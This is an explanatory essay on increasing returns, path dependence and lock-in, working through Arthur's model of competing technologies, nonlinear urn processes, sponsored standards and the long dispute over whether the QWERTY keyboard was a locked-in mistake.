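# Increasing returns, path dependence and lock-in, and whether AI-driven feedback can entrench outcomes that defend themselves

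## How positive feedback can end in lock-in, and what it means to defend an outcome

Increasing returns, path dependence and lock-in are economists' terms for parts of one process. A product, technical standard or habit gains an early lead, the lead attracts more people, and eventually switching becomes so hard that hardly anyone does it. The economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David developed these ideas in the 1980s, mostly with competing technologies in mind, and political scientists and students of organisations later took them up. The same reasoning applies to markets for AI and to the software agents and people that now depend on it. There, a further question is whether an established outcome lasts because nothing dislodges it or because something in the system acts to keep it in place.

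When parents at a school start using a new messaging app, each family that joins makes the app a little more useful to the families that have not, so more of them join. This is positive feedback, a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction. Dobusch and Schüßler (2012), in *Theorizing Path Dependence*, give an easily checked definition for social processes, in which an action becomes more likely if the same people, or others, took it earlier. Negative feedback cancels part of the change that set it off. For example, when oil prices jump, people burn less and companies drill more, and the price comes down again.

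A runaway process usually stops growing when it runs out of room, as the app does once every family has it. *Leverage Points*, a summary of the systems theorist Donella Meadows's ideas, uses the example of epidemics, in which infections cause more infections until a balancing loop catches up. The feedback continues after growth ends, though. Families who once joined to reach the others now stay because deleting the app would mean losing touch with them.

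### Where increasing returns come from

An option has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more attractive the more people have already chosen it. For a long time economists treated the opposite case, diminishing returns, as the normal one. Norway, for example, has a limited number of good sites for hydroelectric power. Once companies have built on them, each further unit of hydropower costs more, so hydro and oil end up sharing the market. W. Brian Arthur's *Increasing Returns* contrasts this with markets in which whoever gets ahead, by strategy or by luck, gains further advantage and may come to dominate without being the best.

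In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson sets out Arthur's four sources of increasing returns. One is large fixed costs. A product that is expensive to set up and cheap to reproduce costs less per unit with every sale, which rewards sticking to a single option. Another is learning by use, because people get better at what they do often and their experience leads to improvements in the product.

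Network effects are another source of positive feedback. A product is worth more to each user the more users or compatible products it has, as a telephone is more useful when it can reach more people. Dobusch and Schüßler distinguish this direct effect from an indirect one, in which a popular product attracts more and better complements, as an operating system with many users attracts software. The last source is expectations. Buyers avoid an option they think will lose, because they fear it will go unsupported, and choose one they think will win. If enough buyers expect an option to win, their choices can make it win.

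### History that matters, and exits that cost too much

Path dependence means that where a process ends up depends on the order of earlier events, including small or chance ones. Pierson illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw raises one colour's share from half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw shifts the proportions by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the mixture settles. A hundred trials will probably give a hundred different mixtures, and nobody can predict which mixture a given trial will produce.

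In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), David calls a process path dependent if it cannot escape the influence of its history, unlike one that reaches the same result whatever happens along the way. This definition covers the urn and many other processes.

None of this implies that the result is hard to leave. If someone adds five hundred red balls to the urn, later draws continue from the new mixture, and nothing resists or reverses the change. Pierson complains that social scientists have often confused the two ideas. Some use path dependence to mean only that earlier events affect later ones, while others mean that reversing course has become very difficult. Pierson adopts the second, narrower sense. A separate term for the difficulty of leaving is more useful here, so lock-in will mean a state in which leaving an established outcome takes more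 money, effort or other sacrifice than those who could leave will accept, even if another outcome would be as good or better.

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an example of path dependence. More than half of the world's routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although engineers have mostly preferred a broader one. The economic historian Douglas Puffert traces the 4-foot-8½-inch gauge to George Stephenson, who knew it from his previous job on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it when he built the early modern railways.

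The lock-in persists even though no original equipment survives, because track and wheels must fit each other and never wear out all at once, so each replacement has to match what is already there. A company that converted everything would still lose the through traffic from its neighbours unless they converted too. These obstacles are switching costs, meaning what a user must spend, relearn or give up to move to an alternative. Here they include the work of getting several companies to convert together.

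David insists that an outcome can be locked in without being bad. A system can lock in to the best arrangement available, to one as good as any other, or to one that everybody would rather have avoided. In the last case, people may keep doing something even though they would all be happier doing something else together, because no one gains by moving alone and each has too little information to count on the others to move too. How often markets get stuck like this has long been disputed, and the QWERTY keyboard is the best-known disputed case.

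Borrowing a term from the study of dynamical systems, David describes lock-in as entry into a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a system moves to the same resting outcome. A system leaves its basin only if something from outside pushes it over the rim or reshapes the basin. David's example of reshaping is American telephony, where microwave transmission in the 1950s undermined the regulatory regime that had held the industry in place, and the break-up of AT&T eventually followed.

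### Outcomes that return, and outcomes that something defends

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom. Gravity and the curve of the bowl bring it back, and nothing monitors it. Such an outcome is self-maintaining, meaning that ordinary feedback restores it after a small disturbance without anyone acting to do so.

A room with a thermostat also recovers after someone opens a window, but through a different mechanism. A sensor compares the temperature with a setting, and the furnace comes on when the room falls below it. The correction takes time, and Meadows points out in *Thinking in Systems* (2008) that heat keeps leaking in the meantime, so people learn to set the dial slightly above the temperature they want. The furnace also burns fuel, which somebody has to pay for. The room's temperature is a defended outcome, meaning that some part of the system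 detects departures from it and acts to reverse them, using resources to do so or switching methods when one fails. "Defended" doesn't imply awareness or intention, since a thermostat has neither.

The two kinds behave differently when conditions change. If you tilt the bowl, the marble moves to the new lowest point and has no tendency to return to the old one. If the weather turns cold, the furnace runs longer and the room stays close to its previous temperature, as long as the furnace is big enough for the house.

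Ordinary feedback and active defence can occur in the same market. A family that tries another messaging app and finds nobody there will drift back, even if no one noticed it had left. If the owner of the original app tracks which families have stopped logging in and pays for offers to win them back, the owner is also defending the outcome. Owners have good reason to do this. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) explains that switching costs and network effects give sellers lucrative power over customers who have already committed themselves, so firms compete hard beforehand, with low opening prices and introductory offers, to gain that power. Software can also do the monitoring, as some pricing algorithms do when they respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own.

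### Two marks of goal-directed behaviour

Philosophers have worked on a close relative of this distinction since the 1940s, when thermostats and heat-seeking missiles made it natural to speak of machines as having goals. They wanted to say what a missile and a hunting falcon have in common without attributing a mind to the missile. The usual answer is that both are persistent and plastic, terms that Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise prevent that outcome. It is plastic if it can reach the outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. A falcon is plastic because it can head for its prey from anywhere in the field, and persistent because it changes course when the prey moves.

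But the marble has both marks, since it returns after a push and reaches the bottom from every side. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Mark Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem, and examines the repairs that defenders of the theory have proposed. One is to require at least two independent forces that restore the outcome. The body's control of water in the blood meets this condition, since the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, which keeps the concentration near 90%. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also meets it, and nobody thinks the magnet gives the pendulum a goal. Someone wanting the marble at the bottom doesn't give the marble a goal either, because the marble and bowl work exactly as before. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive test can exclude these cases, and that an account of goals has to include value.

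That conclusion matters less for a market or a standard than for a theory of purpose, because one can ask what resists a change, and how, without deciding whether the system as a whole has a goal. The most useful part of plasticity for this question is the ability to reach the same end by another route, which the marble lacks. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* compares a ball rolling into a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose task is to get it to the bottom. If nothing interferes, the ball reaches the bottom in both cases. If a barrier is put across the slope, the lone ball stops against it, but a capable robot lifts the ball over. The biologist E. S. Russell, whom Tugby quotes, described the same feature in 1945 as "the use of alternative means towards the same end".

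### Four questions

Persistence, plasticity and the cost of the furnace's fuel together suggest four questions to put to any outcome that seems entrenched.

1. Does the outcome return when something disturbs it?
2. Is the response aimed at departures from the outcome, or does it follow any disturbance?
3. Does anyone bear a cost to restore the outcome?
4. If something blocks one means of restoring it, does another take its place?

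An outcome that passes only the first test is self-maintaining. A defended outcome must also pass the second and at least one of the last two. The thermostat passes the first three but fails the fourth, because when the furnace breaks, it just keeps signalling to it. With a householder who notices the cold and lights a stove, the warm room passes all four.

Answering the second question requires a comparison. A shop that lowers its prices after a rival undercuts it may be retaliating, or it may lower them whenever sales fall, whatever the cause. We can tell which only by seeing what the shop does when sales fall for a reason other than a rival.

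The list takes cost from economics, not from the philosophers. Ordinary feedback requires no sacrifice, since the family that returns to the messaging app saves itself trouble by doing so. Somebody who gives up money now to bring an outcome back presumably expects to gain from having it back, so the expense is good evidence of a defence, though not proof. The fourth question also needs caution, because of Bedau's pendulum. When the magnet is removed, gravity still brings the bob to rest, but gravity was pulling all along. Evidence of a substitute means therefore has to show that behaviour changed after the original means was blocked.

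The answers can come in degrees. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measured persistence and plasticity in bacteria swimming towards a chemical attractant and in a person following a gradient of heat. They treated both as continuous quantities and found them partly independent of each other.

A harder problem is that an outcome nobody has challenged gives no sign of how it would respond. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its posture fits a wish to catch a mouse and equally a wish to catch a bird, and only the arrival of a mouse would help to decide between them. A dominant firm with no serious rival presents much the same problem. To settle the matter, someone would have to observe a departure from the outcome or cause one in an experiment, and such evidence is scarce. Each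 case below therefore covers only those of the four questions that its evidence bears on.

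## The model of two competing technologies

Economists had long known that increasing returns could let one firm take a whole market, but which firm it would be could not be worked out from costs and demand. Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 that the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". In the 1980s Arthur proposed treating the market as a process that develops one purchase at a time and is affected by chance. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983) applied this approach to two technologies. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

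### One purchase at a time

In the model, many people each use an old machine that works perfectly until it fails. The owner must then replace it with technology A or technology B, and keeps the replacement for good. Each technology improves as more people buy it, but a machine already bought does not, so buyers care how many people chose before them and not how many will follow. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Only the order in which the old machines fail is left to chance. An observer cannot know that order, so to the observer the next buyer is equally likely to be of either type.

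To put numbers on this, suppose each buyer gets 10 from the technology they like better and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the one they choose. If 60 people have bought A and 45 have bought B, someone with a taste for B gets 14.5 from B and 14 from A, and buys B. If 70 people have bought A, the same person gets 15 from A and buys that instead. In general, someone with a taste for B will choose A when

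8 + 0.1 × (earlier buyers of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (earlier buyers of B),

which is the same as saying that A leads by more than 20. The threshold is the gap in taste, 2, divided by the gain per earlier buyer, 0.1. By the same sum, people with a taste for A switch to B once B leads by more than 20.

Between those two thresholds, everyone buys according to their own taste. Each purchase raises or lowers A's lead by one with equal probability, so the lead follows a random walk. Once it reaches 21, both types buy A, so every later purchase adds to the lead and B never sells again. A threshold like this is called an absorbing barrier.

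The walk lasts 441 purchases on average. If the lead is d, the next toss makes it d + 1 or d − 1, and the average of the two squares is d² + 1. Each purchase therefore adds exactly one to the average squared lead, which starts at zero, and the walk ends when the squared lead reaches 21², or 441. Half of all runs are over by about the 335th purchase, and one in thirteen lasts past the thousandth. A and B are equally likely to win because the two barriers are equally far from the start.

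A technology is more likely to win if the people who favor its rival have a weaker preference. Suppose people with a taste for B prefer it by only 1, so they switch to A once A leads by more than 10. A then needs a lead of 11 to win, while B still needs a lead of 21. In a fair game the average lead stays at zero, so A's chance of winning times 11 must equal B's chance times 21, and A wins about 66% of the time.

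Stronger feedback brings the barriers closer. With a gain of 0.2 per earlier buyer instead of 0.1, buyers switch to the leading technology once its lead exceeds 10, and the average number of purchases before lock-in falls from 441 to 121. In simulations in *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a thesis on sequential technology choice, stronger learning effects also brought lock-in sooner and raised the chance of locking in the inferior technology.

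### Constant and diminishing returns

Without the 0.1, returns are constant and people always buy what they like. The lead wanders forever, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of purchases, to about 100 after 10,000 purchases and about 1,000 after a million. The leader's market share at those points is about 50.5% and 50.05%, so the shares approach one half even as the lead grows.

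Diminishing returns, as when the good hydroelectric sites run out, can be represented by subtracting 0.1 from a technology's payoff for each of its earlier buyers. Once A leads by more than 20 buyers, even people with a taste for A buy B, and the lead shrinks. The walk has reflecting barriers that keep the lead within 21 of zero, so the two technologies share the market almost exactly equally. This outcome is stable, like the marble in its bowl. If a tax break carried A to a lead of 500 and then expired, every buyer would choose B until the lead was back within that range.

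### What it costs to push back

Suppose again that returns are increasing, A leads by 200, and a government wants the next buyer to choose B. A buyer with a taste for B gets 2 more from B because of that taste, but A's lead is worth 20, so the government must pay just over 18 to change the buyer's choice. A buyer with a taste for A would need just over 22. When the market first locked in, at a lead of 21, just over 0.1 would have been enough to sway the buyer with a taste for B. Each purchase since then has raised the required payment by 0.1, even though nobody has tried to resist a switch to B.

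Turning the market around takes more than one payment. If the government pays each buyer just enough to choose B, 180 purchases cut A's lead from 200 to 20, at a total cost of about 1,990. If the payments stop there, A still has a 41 in 42 chance of winning, because it is one step from its barrier and B is 41 steps from its own. Subsidising another 41 purchases would cost only about 40 in all and would lock the market in to B. This is why Arthur warns that governments who subsidise a lagging technology to keep two in balance put themselves on a razor's edge, since small subsidies achieve nothing and large ones drive out the leader.

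A temporary subsidy that moved 50 buyers to B would leave A with a lead of 150, and the next unsubsidised buyer would choose A. The market returns to A only because each buyer still makes the same comparison. Lock-in in this model therefore maintains itself, but nothing acts to defend it, however expensive it becomes to move the market.

### Four properties

Arthur draws four conclusions about markets with increasing returns. They are unpredictable, because in his example an observer who knows every taste and payoff can be sure that one technology will win but can only give even odds on which. They become inflexible, meaning that after a certain point a small tax or subsidy no longer changes anyone's choice. They are non-ergodic, meaning that the effects of small events don't average out, so different sequences of them lead to different market shares. And they may be inefficient, because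 buyers may pass up a technology that would have served them better.

Arthur compares the three regimes in this way:

| Returns | Long-run shares | Predictable | Flexible | Ergodic | Always efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Half each | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Half each | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | All to one | No | No | No | No |

Under constant returns, the market is inflexible because a buyer whose preference is worth 2 will not switch for a subsidy of 0.01, and one technology's lead never brings anyone close to switching.

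The outcome in the worked example is not inefficient, because A and B improve at the same rate and half the buyers get their second choice whichever wins. For the market to settle on the worse technology, the two have to improve at different rates. Suppose all buyers are alike, and each gets a benefit of 10 plus 0.1 per earlier buyer from A, or 8 plus 0.3 per earlier buyer from B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. After a hundred purchases, the next buyer gets 20 from A, but would have got 38 from B if the first hundred had bought it. Each buyer still chooses sensibly, because B offers only 8 to the first person who tries it. In Arthur's diagnosis, the problem is that later buyers can't pay earlier ones to explore. A patent-like right to compensation would help only partly, because a narrow right is easy to get around and a broad one stops others from exploring. The dispute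 over the QWERTY keyboard is about how often such mistakes happen in real markets.

In a non-ergodic process, small early events can decide which technology wins, so a historical explanation can't assume that the winner was better. Steam and petrol engines, for example, competed to power early cars. Arthur dates petrol's decisive edge in North America to 1896–98, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead of their steam rivals, and cites engineering work suggesting that steam, properly developed, might have been preferable. That is a guess about engines that nobody developed, so it can't prove that the market erred, but it makes petrol's win weaker evidence that petrol was better.

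Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, a commentary on the 1989 article, points out that path dependence differs from sensitivity to initial conditions, the property known from chaos theory. Every run of Arthur's model starts from a lead of zero, and the runs diverge because buyers arrive in different orders.

### Where market shares can settle

Buyers in this model respond to the difference in the number of adopters between the two technologies. People often respond to proportions instead, for example when they copy what most of their acquaintances use. Urn models cover that case and also show when two technologies can coexist.

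In the urn described earlier, the chance of adding a red ball equals the share of red balls, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall. George Pólya proved in 1931 that the share settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987), in *Non-Linear Urn Processes*, allowed the chance of adding a red ball to depend on the share in other ways. Call the share x and the chance f(x). With n balls in the urn, the next one changes the share on average by

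(f(x) − x) / (n + 1).

So the share tends to rise where f(x) is greater than x and fall where it is smaller, and it can come to rest only where the two are equal. Some of these resting points are stable, because a share slightly above drifts down and a share slightly below drifts up. Others are unstable, because a share slightly away from them tends to drift farther away. The steps keep shrinking, but the share does not stall on the way, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no upper limit. Under fairly general conditions, the share ends up at one of the stable points with probability one.

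In the simplest application, a manager who knows little about two technologies asks a few randomly chosen users which one they have and goes with the majority. The example comes from *A Generalized Urn Problem and Its Applications* by Artur, Ermol'ev and Kaniovskii (names as respelled in the translation from Russian). If the manager asks only one person, this is Pólya's urn, and any split can result. If the manager asks three, the chance of choosing technology A is 3x² − 2x³, where x is A's current share. At a share of 60%, that chance is 64.8%, so A's share tends to grow. The resting points are 0, one half and 1, but one half is unstable, so one technology eventually takes the whole market. If managers went with the minority instead, the share would settle at one half.

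Two technologies can coexist only if something offsets the leader's advantage before it takes the whole market, and imperfect copying is enough. *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics* (Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1991) models buyers who each follow the majority of a sample with some fixed probability and otherwise follow the minority. If buyers ask three people and follow the majority 90% of the time, the stable shares are about 85% and 15%. Either technology can end up with the larger share, depending on chance, but the other survives. The paper states this result for any probability above one half, but with samples of three the probability must exceed five in six for a lead to sustain itself. At 80%, for example, a technology with 60% of the market attracts the next buyer with a probability of 58.9%, so the market drifts back to an even split.

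Two technologies can also both stay in use because users have different needs. Arthur's example is cotton spinning, where the ring frame and the older spinning mule shared the market until the 1920s. Ring frames worked well with a narrow range of cotton grades. Mules were less efficient but could handle a wider range, and manufacturers did not all have access to the same cotton.

### Which assumptions the result needs

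The result depends heavily on the two types of buyer being equally common. If 55 of every 100 buyers naturally prefer A, and the barriers stay at 21, A wins in about 98.5% of runs. Small events decide the outcome when tastes are nearly balanced. When they are not, the market still locks in, but the more popular technology almost always wins, and an observer could predict the winner.

Arthur also assumes an endless supply of buyers, and notes that lock-in is no longer certain if the number is finite. In the worked example, lock-in would happen about 7% of the time in a town with a hundred buyers.

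The model also assumes that technologies improve forever. If each instead stops improving after its hundredth buyer, learning adds at most 10. If neither technology pulls more than 20 ahead before one of them reaches that ceiling, both end up fully improved, and buyers follow their tastes and split evenly from then on. This happens in about three runs out of four. The ceiling also limits how strong lock-in can be. If A pulls away when B has had 30 buyers, someone with a taste for B gets 13 from B and never more than 18 from A, so a subsidy of 5 is enough to offset the difference, no matter how many people have bought A. Lock-in therefore doesn't require unbounded returns, but the total gain from adoption must exceed the gap in tastes and must still be growing when one technology gets ahead.

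Compatibility weakens the feedback. Suppose an adapter gives buyers of each technology half the benefit of the other's earlier buyers. A lead of one is then worth 0.05 instead of 0.1, so buyers switch only when the other technology leads by more than 40, and the average number of purchases before lock-in rises from 441 to 1,681. If the adapter passes on 90% of the benefit, the average is about 40,000, and if it passes on all of it, lock-in doesn't occur.

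Buyers in the model never replace their machines. If they could do so freely, people stuck with the losing technology would join the winner, and its lead would grow faster. To undo lock-in, users of the winner would have to leave together. But if machines wear out and only current users count, the lead can never exceed the number of users. With 500 users, the subsidy needed for someone who prefers B would level off at 48. In some models of reliance on AI, going back is also harder because users lose the skills they would need.

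Expectations speed up lock-in. Arthur gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver prefers either side of the road. Drivers care what others will do tomorrow, so if a slight majority drives on the left, others have good reason to expect more drivers there and to join them. With the earlier numbers, suppose each future buyer also adds 0.1 to a technology's payoff, and everyone expects the next 50 people to choose A. That belief adds 5 to A's payoff, which outweighs a preference for B worth 2. People who prefer B will then buy A even when it has no lead, and the expectation comes true. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that even rational expectations about later buyers' choices can make lock-in worse.

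### Technologies with owners

The model's results depend most on the assumption that nobody owns A or B. In *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, Katz and Shapiro (1986) call a technology "sponsored" if someone has property rights in it and is therefore willing to invest in promoting it, even at a loss early on.

The worked example shows why this can pay. Suppose A's owner can tell buyers apart and pays those with a taste for B just enough to take A. The first such payment is 2, and the amount needed falls by 0.1 with each sale. After 21 sales the market is locked in, and the owner has spent about 10 in all. Reversing the same market at a lead of 200 costs about 2,000. Arthur similarly advises governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process at the outset, because timing matters a great deal under increasing returns, though little under diminishing ones.

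Which technology wins depends on which has a sponsor. Katz and Shapiro find that with no sponsors, the technology that is better today has the advantage. If only one has a sponsor, it may win even if it is inferior. If both have sponsors, the technology that will be better tomorrow has the advantage. Farrell and Klemperer explain this last case by noting that a sponsor who expects to have the better product later also expects larger profits later, and so can afford a lower price now. They add that this link between later quality and a lower price now often fails, in which case networks that appeal to early customers thrive and late developers struggle.

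An early push can also come from a customer. Most of the world's nuclear power reactors use ordinary "light" water, a design many engineers considered inferior to the alternatives. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) attributes its dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines. When civilian buyers entered the market, light water was already well ahead. This fits the model's account of an early lead, though the Navy's programme was much larger than the small events in the model.

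Once a market has locked in to A, anyone who owns A has a stake in keeping it that way. At a lead of 200, a government would have to pay 18 to get someone who prefers B to choose it. If B is free, A's owner could charge that person roughly the same amount before they chose B instead. If the owner charges more, say 20, people who prefer B choose it again and the two technologies coexist. Dosi and colleagues study firms that cut prices until they reach a target share and then raise them, a policy that combines positive and negative feedback. Farrell and Klemperer describe a similar effect with switching costs. A firm with many old customers that must charge old and new customers the same price tends to keep its price high and leave new customers to smaller rivals.

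Unlike the buyers in Arthur's model, an owner can also match a rival's discounts or refuse to allow an adapter. Katz and Shapiro find that markets tend to supply too little compatibility, although too much standardisation is also possible. Farrell and Klemperer argue that dominant firms in particular often profit from incompatibility, and that firms may spend money to create and defend it.

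## The QWERTY keyboard and the dispute over whether markets lock in mistakes

Arthur's model shows that buyers who each choose sensibly can lead a market to adopt the worse of two technologies, but it cannot show that this has happened in any real market. Economists have argued most over whether it happened with the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David proposed the keyboard as an example in a short article in 1985, and the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have led the opposition since 1990.

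### How the layout won

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, filed for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Each key swung a metal bar with a letter on its end up against the underside of the paper. Bars that rose in quick succession often jammed, and because the typist couldn't see the letters being printed, he might not notice until the page held a string of identical letters. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys from their original alphabetical order to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics finished the layout.

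According to David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), one of the last changes Remington's mechanics made was to move R into the top row, which then held every letter a salesman needed to type the brand name TYPE WRITER quickly. Kay notes in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that no document confirms this story. But a random arrangement would put all seven letters in the ten-letter top row only about once in 5,500 attempts, so the placement was probably deliberate.

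The machine cost $125, and the business nearly went bankrupt during the slump of the 1870s. In 1880 there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Rivals soon appeared, including the Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters, which had no typebars to jam. Their "Ideal" keyboard had D, H, I, A, T, E, N, S, O and R in the home row, where the fingers rest, and those ten letters can spell more than 70% of English words. By the mid-1890s, however, American manufacturers were settling on QWERTY, and over the next ten years even the main makers of machines without typebars began offering it as an option.

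David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Instructors taught it on Remington's layout from the start. Offices wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in offices. David calls this need for machines and skills to match "technical interrelatedness."

The whole system of machines and trained typists had economies of scale. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY slightly more worth learning, and each typist who learned it made QWERTY machines a better buy for other offices. David pictures typists choosing which layout to learn in random order, much as buyers arrive in Arthur's model, so a small early lead could grow until one layout had the whole market.

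Finally, trained habits were hard to undo. By the 1890s manufacturers could change a machine's layout cheaply, but retraining a typist was expensive. Employers had little reason to pay for it, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. So manufacturers built machines with the layout typists already knew.

David concluded that competition had standardised the industry too early on the "wrong system". Much of the evidence that it was wrong came from comparisons with a later layout, which August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in 1936. David repeated a claim that US Navy experiments had shown retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

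### What the typing trials found

Dvorak's design put the most frequently used letters on the home row, where the fingers rest. *Time* magazine reported that typists made 32% of their strokes on the home row with the standard keyboard and 70% with Dvorak's. Using the home row more does not necessarily mean typing faster. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* and concluded that QWERTY was "about as good a design as any alternative".

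Liebowitz and Margolis recount in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) that several major libraries failed to produce the Navy report, and that they eventually got a copy from a Vermont organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts. In the Navy's 1944 trial, 14 typists practised on Dvorak machines for 83 hours and improved from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%. Another 18 practised on QWERTY, starting at 29 words a minute, and gained 28%.

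The two groups were not comparable, and the Navy's report didn't measure them in the same way. It used the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, but for the QWERTY group it averaged the first four tests and the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the finishing speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the change at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also cite a statement by Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, that Dvorak, who was then a naval officer and owned the patent on his keyboard, had conducted the trial himself.

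In 1956 Strong ran a test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for four hours a day, and took well over 25 days to get back to their old speeds. They then kept practising, as did ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never repay its cost and advised the government to give its typists more QWERTY practice instead.

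The comparison group matters because extra practice makes most people faster on any keyboard, but two later trials lacked one. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours than they had been on QWERTY. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists reached 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Lewin writes in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001) that Liebowitz and Margolis don't consider Strong's test faultless but object that almost everyone who wrote about the keyboard, including David, ignored it.

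Retraining trials show whether an experienced typist should switch. They are much weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn, and estimates of Dvorak's advantage vary. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%.

Even the higher figure gives an experienced typist little reason to change. Suppose it takes 100 hours of practice to type 10% faster, and the typist types for two hours a day. Switching saves about 11 minutes a day, so recovering the practice time takes 550 days of typing, or more than two working years. At 2.6%, it takes about eight working years. A beginner has to practice one layout or the other anyway, so gets any advantage without extra practice. QWERTY could therefore be the worse layout to teach beginners and still not be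 worth abandoning for anyone who already knows it.

### Whether QWERTY won on merit

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the history. Popular accounts credit QWERTY's success to a contest in Cincinnati in 1888, when Frank McGurrin, a touch typist on a Remington, easily beat Louis Taub, who typed on a Caligraph with a few fingers. But typing contests were common, and Remington didn't win them all. In 1889 the *New York Times* reported that Thomas Osborne had typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Manufacturers also ran placement services for typists and could have trained them on a better keyboard if they had one. Converting an old typewriter cost only $5 in the 1930s.

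Puffert notes that this misses David's main mechanism. David gave the Cincinnati contest only a modest role, as a demonstration of touch typing, and attributed QWERTY's lead to independent schools and manuals that taught touch typing on it first. Liebowitz and Margolis show that manufacturers could have offered rival training, but not that they did so in the years that mattered. They also take the low cost of conversion as evidence that a better layout could have entered the market, but in David's account it is why manufacturers gave up their own layouts and adopted the one typists already knew.

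Kay, an economist at the University of Strathclyde, argues that the QWERTY layout was well engineered. In a Remington the typebars hung in a circle, and the ones most likely to jam were neighbours. Digits and punctuation marks could separate many of the letters, but with 26 letters on 44 bars, some had to hang side by side. QWERTY puts letters next to each other that rarely occur together in English. H and N, for example, are both common, but they are hardly ever adjacent in a word outside names such as John.

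Kay tested this by counting how often two neighbouring typebars would have struck in succession when typing *A Tale of Two Cities*. On an 1896 Remington, this would have happened about once every 860 words with QWERTY, once every 27 with Dvorak's layout and once every 14 with an alphabetical one.

Foreign versions followed the same rule. The Italian keyboard swapped Z and W because Z is common in Italian and W is almost absent. Four pairs of adjacent letters on QWERTY, all including Z, occur 3,375 times in Alessandro Manzoni's novel *I promessi sposi*, while the four pairs that replace them on the Italian keyboard occur three times. Spanish typists got plain QWERTY, although the French or Italian layout would have suited their language far better. Kay tentatively suggests that Spain's market was too small for manufacturers to adapt the layout, and that American exporters brought their own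 standard there.

Kay concludes that QWERTY won on technical merit and not by historical accident, so a rerun of history would give the same result. This is convincing for the typewriters of the 1870s but explains much less about the 1890s. By then QWERTY's most valuable feature was the number of people who had learned it, and manufacturers whose machines could not jam were adding it to their range.

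### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis later turned from the keyboard to what would count as a market's mistake. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguished three degrees of path dependence and illustrated them with invented versions of the contest between two home video cassette formats, VHS and Betamax.

In first-degree path dependence, history decides the outcome but leaves nobody worse off, as would be the case if VHS and Betamax were equally good and VHS won by chance. In second-degree path dependence, people regret a choice for reasons they could not have foreseen. Buyers might have settled on VHS and found out years later that Betamax would have improved more. In third-degree path dependence, people end up with the worse option even though they had enough information to identify the better one and a workable way to reach it. For example,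 most buyers might have preferred Betamax, but each bought VHS because they did not know that the others felt the same.

In their view, only the third degree is a market failure, because in the other two nobody could have done better with what was known at the time. Their test is remediability, meaning that some feasible arrangement would have produced a better outcome even after counting all the costs of bringing it about. They expect few cases to pass, because anyone who spots one can profit from fixing it.

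In the earlier example, technology A gives each buyer 10 plus 0.1 per earlier buyer, and technology B gives 8 plus 0.3. If nobody intervenes, everyone buys A. But an owner of B could pay the first buyer just over 2 to choose it, the second just over 1.7, and so on. After seven such payments, totaling about 8, buyers would prefer B without being paid. A hundred buyers would get a total benefit of 2,285 from B, against 1,495 from A, so the owner could easily recover the 8 by charging later buyers more. This works only if B has an owner who knows how good it will become and can collect from those who benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis think lock-in to a remediable mistake is unlikely because it requires that somebody knows better but nobody acts on that knowledge.

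### David's reply

David answered that the definition of third-degree path dependence excludes almost every case. If everyone would gain from a change even after paying for the negotiations, the guarantees and the conversion, rational people would already have made it. The rarity of such cases is therefore little evidence of how much harm history can do.

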